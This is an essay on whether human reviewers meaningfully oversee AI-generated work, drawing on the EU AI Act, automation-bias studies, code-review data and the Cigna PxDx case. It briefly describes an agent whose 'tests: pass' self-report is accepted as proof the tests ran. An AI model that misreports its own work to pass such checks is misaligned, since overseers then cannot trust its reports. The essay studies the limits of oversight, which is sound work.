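The AI Act's main oversight duties require human involvement, and a firm gains no exemption by providing it. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

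These articles address causes of token approval that the other laws mostly don't cover. An overseer who lacks the authority to reject a system's output, or who can't see why the system produced it, can do little more than agree. The consultation draft of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on Article 14 to help explain what human intervention should mean under the GDPR. But Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system and does much less to ensure that they do so in a particular case, so a system can meet every design requirement while its overseer approves outputs without reviewing them.

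The Act goes further for certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. A second reviewer helps most when the two work independently. If each expects the other to catch mistakes, their two reviews together may be less thorough than one careful review.

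None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a European job applicant who wants to know whether a person really considered their application must rely mainly on Article 22.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these may make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that the policies generally assumed people could oversee algorithms well, but the experiments Green reviewed suggested that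 people are poor at noticing an algorithm's errors and at judging when to follow its advice.

If Green is right, requiring oversight fails to catch errors and also makes a flawed system seem acceptable. It lets the agency and the company that sold the system blame the overseer when something goes wrong. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, even though the company behind the score kept its method secret. The court reasoned in part that judges would keep their discretion and not treat the score as decisive. If judges cannot tell when a score is wrong, their discretion protects defendants much less than the court supposed.

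Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process. A bank that wanted employees to review automated refusals could do the equivalent by giving them past applications, some of which the software had wrongly refused, and counting how many mistakes they caught. If the employees caught 10 out of 100 mistakes, the bank could not present them as the safeguard that made the software acceptable.

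Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be involved not only to catch errors but also to justify a decision, slow the process down or treat the people affected with respect. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role and provide what it requires. This is a fair correction to any test that counts only mistakes, but it doesn't help the bank if the bank has told its regulator that the employees are there to catch mistakes.

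Johann Laux, in a 2023 article on the AI Act, accepts that human overseers can be incompetent or biased, and proposes rules that do not take their judgment on trust. Overseers might decide in groups, serve for limited periods and have to give reasons that others can challenge. These measures are compatible with Green's proposal, because an agency could test whether they help. They would be expensive for a bank that handles thousands of applications a day, though perhaps not for one that automates only its largest loans.

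Under Green's rule, an agency that can't show that its oversight works might keep using tired officials who make more mistakes than the algorithm would, even though those officials don't have to pass a test. A fair version of the rule would compare the whole new process, including its reviewers, with the one it replaces. That comparison could sometimes favour the algorithm with no reviewer. The agency would then need another reason to keep a reviewer, or would have to admit that the reviewer was there for show.

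Green was writing about governments, and the public doesn't vote on a consulting firm's software. A regulator could still ask for the same evidence. Under Article 50(4), for example, it could give a publisher's editors an AI-written article containing five false statements and count how many they found. The current code requires the publisher to provide only a policy and a name.

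## How often reviewers catch AI errors

Psychologists studied how people respond to faulty automated advice long before language models existed. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with a computerised aid designed to be wrong at times. The students overlooked problems when the aid raised no alarm, and followed its instructions even when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call both errors automation bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024). The partner in the bus example could make both, by accepting the invented battery figure and by not noticing a cost that the report left out.

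### Does accountability help?

Skitka's team told some of the students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those students made fewer of these errors. The result supports a common argument for approval steps, that people check more carefully when their name is on the work.

But in an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published in 1998, telling commercial pilots that they were accountable made no difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Perhaps the instruction worked on students because they otherwise had little reason to care, while the pilots already cared as much as they were going to. A partner in a consulting firm is probably more like the pilots.

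The kind of accountability also seems to matter. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think harder mainly when they know in advance that they must explain their decision process to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. A partner who answers only to a manager who wants forty reports out by Friday doesn't meet the last condition, because the partner already knows the manager's views.

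Recent trials with language models have mostly varied factors other than what the reviewer stands to lose. The closest evidence may be a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites it as showing that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. This suggests that an approver with more to lose will check more, if they have the time.

### Physicians given wrong advice

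Most of the recent trials are in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

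Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. The scores understate the effect of the errors because they average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three.

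That trial doesn't give a catch rate, which is the share of errors that a reviewer notices and rejects. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring one. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA, along with the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these, or 65 percent.

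When the physicians thought that none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they resisted it in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source did, they resisted it in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't assign these ratings at random, and a physician who was already wavering may have read the sources generously. Still, the result suggests that firms may miss errors even if they tell approvers to check the footnotes. If the bus report had cited a real study that almost supported its battery figure, looking it up could have reassured the partner.

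Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

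Some professionals do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 observations with help from an AI model that was wrong in 120 of them. Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. It is unclear why the pathologists did better than the radiologists, since both groups could examine the tissue or mammograms themselves. The pathologists' cases may have been easier, or they may have trusted the model less.

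### Code and summaries

A physician reviewing a diagnosis has one answer to judge, while approvers in firms more often face a long piece of work with a fault somewhere in it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people overseeing an AI agent on tasks that sometimes contained a "silent defect", which causes no visible failure. Participants found and fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, and 1 of 11 when one successful task came in between. These numbers are small, but a single success seems to have been enough to make participants less careful again.

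Participants who missed a defect were often very confident, and seeing the previous round's outcome did not make them less confident. Those who found one tended to take longer and pause more without typing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same overconfidence in a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, and attributes it to the checks they ran. They used generic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, when they needed checks aimed at a particular fault. For software that calculates daily interest, such a check might be entering 29 February.

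Reviewers of real code also let faults through. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined security fixes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects. Many contained known kinds of weakness, and the projects accepted many of these. When they rejected a fix, it was often because of inactivity or missing tests rather than a clear technical fault.

The best figures for written work concern omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, gave three clinicians AI-written summaries of medical records and conversations, with the originals, and asked them to mark important content missing from the summaries. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4 percent of the omissions, in about 11 minutes per review. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, call this rate an optimistic upper bound. They also cite a study in which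 twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports, an easier task. The radiologists caught 61.8 percent on average, but individual rates ranged from 42 to 92 percent, so a firm's catch rate may depend heavily on who approves the work.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that reviewing an AI-drafted legal document can't reveal what the draft left out, even in principle. A lawyer can look up a fabricated case cited in the draft, but has to do the research again to find a binding precedent that the AI system missed. This argument is convincing for legal research, which has no fixed list of relevant cases, but less so for a summary of a known document. Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers performed close to chance when asked whether anything was missing from a clinical note. The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in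 the note, a method a person could also use.

### From a study to a firm

These experiments show that competent people often let AI errors through, even soon after training in how to spot them. A firm can't use the results to predict how often its own approvers will do so, because its conditions differ from those in the experiments, and some of the differences would raise the rate while others would lower it.

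Participants in these studies work alone on invented cases or test tasks, and they usually know they are being studied. A partner has a real client and can call the analyst, so the partner might catch a larger share of errors. The AI output in the studies also contains far more errors than most real work, with mistakes in 30 percent of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the ChatGPT recommendations. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 AI-written summary sentences, of which 1.47 percent contained hallucinations. A reviewer who has just read fifty sound sentences may be much less alert than a participant in an experiment.

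Even a low error rate per sentence can produce many faulty documents. At a rate of about 1.5 percent, a report of 1,000 sentences would contain about 15 hallucinations. Fox and colleagues report that 31.3 percent of 565 notes from three commercial AI medical scribes had at least one verified failure.

Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs. The clinicians still caught a larger share of errors than reviewers did in most of the experiments, but an electrocardiogram fits on one page and takes a cardiologist about a minute to read. A sixty-page report on bus batteries is probably closer to the summaries in Bedi's study, where reviewers missed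 half of the errors.

### Why errors get through

Automation bias is partly a way of saving effort. People who have an automated answer look for less evidence elsewhere and think less hard about what they find. Organisations can strengthen the habit. Kahn and colleagues report that crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system leaned towards trusting the machine, while crews of the Navy's AEGIS system leaned towards human judgement. They attribute the difference to training and procedures. A consulting firm that praises partners for fast approvals is also training them to rely on the AI.

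Fluent writing may make errors harder to catch by removing signs of doubt. A junior analyst's draft often becomes vague where the analyst was unsure, and an experienced reviewer learns to check those passages. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that AI output looks excellent throughout, which hides the parts that need scrutiny. For example, Fox and colleagues found that two of the three medical scribes produced notes of telephone consultations that described a physical examination, in the form a doctor would expect. But *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluency a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed had not tested directly.

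There is better evidence that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

A model by Lijo shows that even an unbiased reviewer would check less as errors became rarer. Let q be the share of drafts with a serious defect, κ the average minutes of checking needed to find an existing defect, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes somebody loses later if the reviewer misses it. After V minutes of checking, the reviewer has found an existing defect with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), so the chance that the draft has an undetected defect is q × e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while this chance is above κ/(c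 − R).

Lijo uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which put the threshold at about 0.85 percent. If 5 percent of drafts are defective, the best policy is to check each one for about nine minutes, which catches 83 percent of the defects. If the AI improves and only 1 percent are defective, the best check takes less than a minute and catches 15 percent. In both cases about 0.85 percent of drafts go out with a defect, so in this model a low catch rate doesn't by itself show that the reviewer was careless. A better AI system saves the reviewer time, but the client doesn't get cleaner work until defects become rarer than the threshold, when the best policy is not to check at all.

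The answer changes if someone else bears the loss from a missed defect. If the approver personally loses only 60 of those 600 minutes, the threshold rises to 10 percent, so an approver whose drafts are 5 percent defective has no selfish reason to check them. Accountability could help by making the approver bear more of the loss. The model also depends on the reviewer knowing the error rate, and few approvers do. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. Lijo notes that the experiment is not direct evidence about people.

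Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In *HAIF*, a proposed system for managing teams that use AI, Bara (2026) expects senior staff to catch AI errors well at first, then get worse without noticing after months with less practice. Bara offers no data of his own for this, but a study in Poland provides some. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Still, a partner who no longer drafts reports could plausibly lose some of the ability to judge them.

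### Testing the remedies

Whether an AI system's explanations help reviewers depends on the kind of explanation. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 cases with a language model's advice. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two studies with less favourable results. In one, visual explanations failed to undo the harm from biased AI advice. In the other, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

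*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. A firm that judged such a tool by surveying its approvers could therefore overestimate how much it improved their accuracy.

Confidence scores have done better in at least one trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on assessments by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the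 rest. This is encouraging, but planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. If all four models make the same mistake, the physician sees a wrong answer with a green light, which could be worse than seeing no light.

Bedi and colleagues tested a tool that flags probable omissions from summaries. Together, the clinicians and the tool identified 79.0 percent of the omissions, compared with 50.4 percent for clinicians alone, with no extra time. But clinicians using the tool marked only 60.3 percent themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. They marked only about half of the items the tool flagged, counting both correct and incorrect flags. An automated check suggested that editing improved the summaries about as much without the tool as with it.

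Reviewers could also form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Every physician in Chanda's study did this, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers, though they might have given up more if they had seen the AI's judgement first. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, compared physicians who saw the AI's opinion first with physicians who saw it second. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources. For a long report, forming a full judgement first would mean writing the report, but a partner could jot down a rough estimate of battery costs before opening the draft and ask questions if the draft's figure was far from the estimate.

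Planting test errors makes errors less rare for reviewers. Airport security systems insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images, partly so that screeners regularly have something to find. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that the benefit might fade quickly, so a firm would need to plant errors often. Before issuing the work, it would also have to remove every planted error that its approvers missed. Planting errors would also give the firm the kind of evidence that Green wants from government agencies.

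AI can also help people check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers decided whether a creditor's court papers met each legal requirement for winning a case the debtor had not contested. An AI assistant that pointed them to evidence for each requirement raised their accuracy by 6.0 percent and cut their time by over 25 percent. Breaking the work into specific questions may have helped as much as the AI did.

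Replacing the human reviewer with another AI system is harder to justify. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that guide coding agents. In 109 of the 139 AI-written files that both a person and an AI system had reviewed, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. The AI reviewers commented more on formatting, and people commented more on omissions. Three dedicated AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. That test favours people because it doesn't count problems that only the AI found, but it does suggest that people and AI reviewers catch different things.

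### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Reviewers catch errors, but they also reject correct work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, but better than the person alone when the person was. It also did worse when the task was to choose between options than when it was to create something.

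As an AI system becomes more accurate, a reviewer who once improved its work can start to make it worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors but also changes one in twenty of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and introduces 4. If it gets only 2 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 1 error and introduces about 5.

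In several medical trials, physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In Everett's 2026 trial, physicians with AI also did not clearly beat the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that CORA was right on about 87 percent of the 192 questions that three physicians had each rated, whereas physicians who had seen its answers were right in 83 percent of all their decisions. The two figures cover somewhat different questions, but the physicians don't seem to have added accuracy overall.

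Outside medicine, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm. A firm that lets approvers change AI-drafted decisions should therefore count the good decisions they spoil as well as the errors they catch.

This evidence is a weaker argument against an approval step when the approver can check who is right. A bail judge who disagrees with a risk score can't look up whether the defendant will return to court, but the partner who doubts the battery figure can ask for the study. If the study exists and supports the figure, the partner has lost ten minutes and the report goes out unchanged. The partner therefore doesn't need to be better than the AI system at estimating battery costs, unless they replace its estimate with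 a hunch.

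## What happens when AI output exceeds the time to check it

Asking the analyst for the battery study would have taken ten minutes. But a partner with forty reports to approve on a Friday, however skilled and careful, would need nearly seven hours to ask one such question about each, plus the time to read them. AI makes this shortage of time more likely, because a firm can triple its drafts by running more software, while training a partner takes years.

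### Authority without capacity

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, January 2026) presents a simple model of the problem, based on software development in which AI agents write changes to a program, automated checks run on each change, and a person approves it before it goes live. In this model, a person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to make it and the organisation treats them as having made it, even if they didn't understand it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand the basis for the decision and how it could go wrong well enough to deserve responsibility for it. Capacity requires time, attention and access to the work itself, as well as expertise.

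Romanchuk and Bondar call it a "responsibility vacuum" when a decision takes effect and nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Under this definition, there is still a vacuum if the only person who understands the decision has no authority over it. Suppose the analyst had checked every source in the bus report and knew that the study was missing. There would still be a vacuum, because the analyst had no right to stop the report and the partner, who did, hadn't understood it. In a well-run firm, the analyst would have told the partner.

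The rest of the model compares G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, with H, the number a person can properly verify in that time. When G is no larger than H, the approver can understand everything they approve. As G rises above H, the approver has less time for each decision and checks it less well. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that once G exceeds τH, verification stops working and the approver relies on signals such as a green tick for passed tests. The threshold τ (tau) depends on how hard the decisions are, how expert the approver is and what tools they have. Romanchuk and Bondar describe crossing it as a "phase transition", like water freezing, rather than a gradual loss of quality. When G is far above H, token approval is the norm and nobody has both authority and capacity.

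The argument applies only when a person must formally approve each item, nobody is responsible for a whole batch or the system that produces it, and the organisation values speed over depth. The decisions must also be irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. Many consulting firms would meet all these conditions.

In this model, if G is far above H, even an approver with no automation bias has to rely on the green tick or stop approving. It is therefore a mistake to blame this reliance entirely on approvers' failure to resist automation bias, as is common.

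Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data. They argue that they don't need to know the value of the threshold τ, because for any fixed H, a large enough G will exceed it. That is true if τ exists, but a firm can't use the model to find out whether it has passed the threshold. They also define meaningful verification as a standard for assigning responsibility but don't propose a way to measure it.

### Three times the documents

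Suppose two reviewers each spend six hours a day checking AI-drafted documents, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. Together they can check 36 documents a day. If 5 percent of the documents contain a serious error and the reviewers catch 80 percent of those, they see an average of 1.8 faulty documents a day and miss 0.36, or about one every three days.

The firm then triples its output to 108 documents a day without hiring anyone, which leaves the reviewers 6 minutes and 40 seconds for each document. Suppose their catch rate falls to 40 percent. Of the 5.4 faulty documents that reach them each day, 3.24 go out. That is nine times as many as before, because output has tripled and each document is three times as likely to go out with an error.

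A better AI system could offset this, but its error rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.56 percent to bring escaped errors back to 0.36 a day. That may be too strict a target, since a firm with three times as many clients might accept three times as many errors. Keeping the risk to each client the same would require an error rate of about 1.7 percent.

Both calculations assume that reviewers keep catching 40 percent of errors as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.56 percent, each reviewer would see a faulty document about once every three days, after more than 150 sound ones, and people tend to miss rare errors. If the reviewers stopped catching anything, the AI's error rate would have to be 0.33 percent. Even if they still caught 40 percent, the two reviewers' 12 hours of work a day would only allow the firm to use an AI system with an error rate of 0.56 percent instead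 of 0.33 percent.

### Is there a sharp threshold?

In this example G is three times H. Romanchuk and Bondar might say that the reviewers had crossed the threshold, yet they still catch 40 percent of errors. That figure is an assumption, but it is close to what a smooth decline would produce. In Lijo's model of checking, each extra minute finds slightly less than the minute before. If reviewers catch 80 percent of errors in 20 minutes, the model implies that they would catch about 41 percent in 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

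Sharp thresholds are more plausible for particular checks. Looking up a citation might take two minutes, while comparing a cost estimate with the original contracts might take thirty, and someone who stops after ten may learn nothing useful. But a reviewer under pressure can drop the slow checks and keep the quick ones, in which case their overall catch rate would fall in steps. With the bus report, they might stop checking battery costs long before they stopped checking whether the cited studies exist.

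The case for a threshold may be stronger for understanding than for catching errors, though partly because of how Romanchuk and Bondar define capacity. Under their definition, an approver either understands a decision well enough to deserve responsibility for it or does not. Any pass mark creates a sharp line, even if what it measures changes gradually, just as one point can separate a pass from a fail on an exam. An approver just below the line may still catch many errors.

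The answer affects how the two reviewers should spend their day. They could check 36 of the 108 documents properly and approve the other 72 unread. This would let 3.96 errors through, compared with 3.24 if they checked everything quickly. But if checks of under seven minutes catch nothing, checking everything quickly would let all 5.4 errors through, and it would be better to check 36 documents properly.

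If the reviewers can tell which documents are risky, concentrating on those could work best. If two-thirds of the errors are in the riskiest third of the documents, properly checking that third would reduce escaped errors to 2.52. The reviewers would also understand those 36 documents well enough to answer for them, but not the other 72, even though their names would be on all 108.

### A company that doubled its output

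The best data on a real overload come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026), which studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025.

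The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests, and late in the period the company began to accept some changes on automated approval.

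The number of pull requests without human review grew more than these percentages show. If their share rose from 11 to 32 percent while the total grew to 3.1 times its original size, their number grew about ninefold. The number with a human comment also rose, by roughly two-thirds, because the total grew faster than the share with a comment fell.

That increase roughly matches the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This supports the idea that people have a limited capacity for real review, but not that real review collapses under load, because a collapse should have reduced the number of commented reviews. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the company had not yet reached its threshold, but without a value for τ they could say that about almost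 any result.

The figures are also consistent with a reviewer reading three pull requests a month closely and approving the rest at a glance. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone spent reading, and a reviewer may approve a sound change without comment after reading it carefully. Reviewers were already approving about half of all pull requests without comment before the mandate, so AI didn't introduce the habit, but it greatly increased the number of changes approved this way.

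Real human review also became slower. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of completion times, the time within which 90% of pull requests were completed. For pull requests with a commented human review, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered because more of them skipped this kind of review.

The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on the tools, so other companies may feel the pressure less. Open-source projects seem to have moved in the opposite direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests written by AI agents in public projects. More than half of those merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written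 pull requests.

This may be because volunteers who maintain a project can let a proposal wait for months, whereas the company had a public target to meet. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that their results depend on what counts as a review. Often the only person who examined an agent's work was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

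### What reverted changes can show

As human review decreased at the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code than to add a new feature.

This is a reason to be less alarmed. In the example with 108 documents, each document became three times as likely to go out with an error. If the same had happened to the company's software, and developers had noticed the same fraction of faults as before, the share of reverts should have risen sharply. The human reviews that disappeared may have rarely caught serious faults, automated reviewers may have caught them instead, or the AI-written code may have been better than what it replaced. If any of these explanations is right,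 the company lost less protection than the fall in human review suggests.

Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. The count of reverts therefore leaves out security holes that no one has found and code that works but will be hard to change in two years. He and colleagues had no data on outages or other incidents, and much of the growth in output came in early 2026, which left little time for slow-developing faults to appear before the data ended. They interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out a gradual one.

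Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change. By April 2026, each developer was producing about 2.6 times as many bug fixes, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code. If AI makes a patch almost as quick to write as a revert, developers may revert less even when the code is no better.

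The count also doesn't measure whether anyone understood the changes. A company could have very few reverts but no engineer who can explain how its payment system works, and it might not find out until the system fails. For consulting reports, even a good count of reversals would come too late, because the city can't undo its purchase of 200 buses.

### When more checks make things worse

Many companies respond to a faulty release by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can widen the gap between approval and understanding. Automated checks confirm that a program builds and passes its tests, but not that the tests are sufficient or that the change does what its author intended. Reading the code may take half an hour, while seeing that a check has passed takes a second, so each new check gives a hurried approver another reason not to open the code. Eventually approvers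 stop routinely reading the code, and their real capacity, H, falls even though their hours haven't changed.

Some of these signals may mean very little. Romanchuk and Bondar give an example in which code searches an AI agent's own report for the words "tests: pass" and treats them as proof that the agent ran the tests. If the software later failed, the approver would say they had relied on the check, but the check was based on the agent's report, and nobody in the chain had looked at the software.

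Whether an added check makes things worse depends on whether the goal is to protect clients from errors or to ensure that someone at the firm understands its work. Suppose the firm with 108 documents a day adds a program that removes half of the errors before the two reviewers see them. Even if the reviewers then stopped reading, 2.7 errors a day would go out, compared with 3.24 before. Clients would be better off, but nobody at the firm would understand what it was sending them. If the program removed only a quarter of the errors and the reviewers stopped reading, 4.05 errors a day would go out, and clients would also be worse off. With no one reading, clients in this example benefit only if the program removes more than 40 percent of the errors, the share that the reviewers had been catching.

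Romanchuk and Bondar accept that automated checks improve correctness, so their objection is mainly about responsibility. They also assume that approvers will use the checks as a reason to read less, but approvers could use the time saved to read more. If confirming that sources exist takes 5 of a reviewer's 20 minutes and a program does it reliably, the two reviewers can properly check 48 documents a day instead of 36.

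The software company's experience doesn't clearly support either prediction. Automated review expanded greatly while the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. The automated checks don't seem to have displaced the careful reviews people were already doing or freed anyone to do more of them.

### Slowing down or hiring

Romanchuk and Bondar think a firm in this position has three options. It can limit output to what people can check, make someone responsible for a batch or the whole system instead of each item, or let the system act by itself and accept the consequences as an organisation. They say the first option would lose the advantage of scaling up with AI.

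That seems too pessimistic for much professional work, because checking a document is usually far quicker than writing it. If each of the 108 documents would have taken a person four hours to write, the firm has saved 432 hours of writing a day. Checking them all properly would take 36 hours, a twelfth of the time saved, and the firm would need to hire four more reviewers. Hiring works less well for software, where agents might multiply output by ten again next year and experienced reviewers can be hard to find whatever the pay. It also fails when checking an item costs more than the item is worth, which was the problem that the insurer Cigna set out to solve.

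### Cigna's claim denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used PxDx, a system more than a decade old that checks whether Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the system prepares a denial for a doctor to sign. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

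One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or around 3,000 every working day. Each day's denials would take about an hour at 1.2 seconds per claim, but 250 hours at five minutes per claim.

Unlike the approvers in Romanchuk and Bondar's model, Cigna's doctors weren't overtaken by a sudden rise in output. Former executives told ProPublica that Cigna had paid many inexpensive claims because an ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx let the company deny those claims at little cost. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led its development, said that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors.

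Cigna rejected this account. In a July 2023 statement, it described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". According to Cigna's fact sheet, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically approves 94 percent of the claims it examines. Cigna says the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, and that a provider can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It also says its medical directors do review the mismatches. Becker's reports in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that the directors receive no more than 50 at a time.

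PxDx matches codes against a list, so it is an algorithm but probably not AI. The doctor's signature has the same problem whether the denial came from a language model or a table of codes. Cigna's better argument is that these denials are simple and easy to correct, so a doctor with the patient's file would seldom add much. If so, Cigna had little reason to involve a doctor, except that many states require one to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. California has since tightened its version of that rule with SB 1120.

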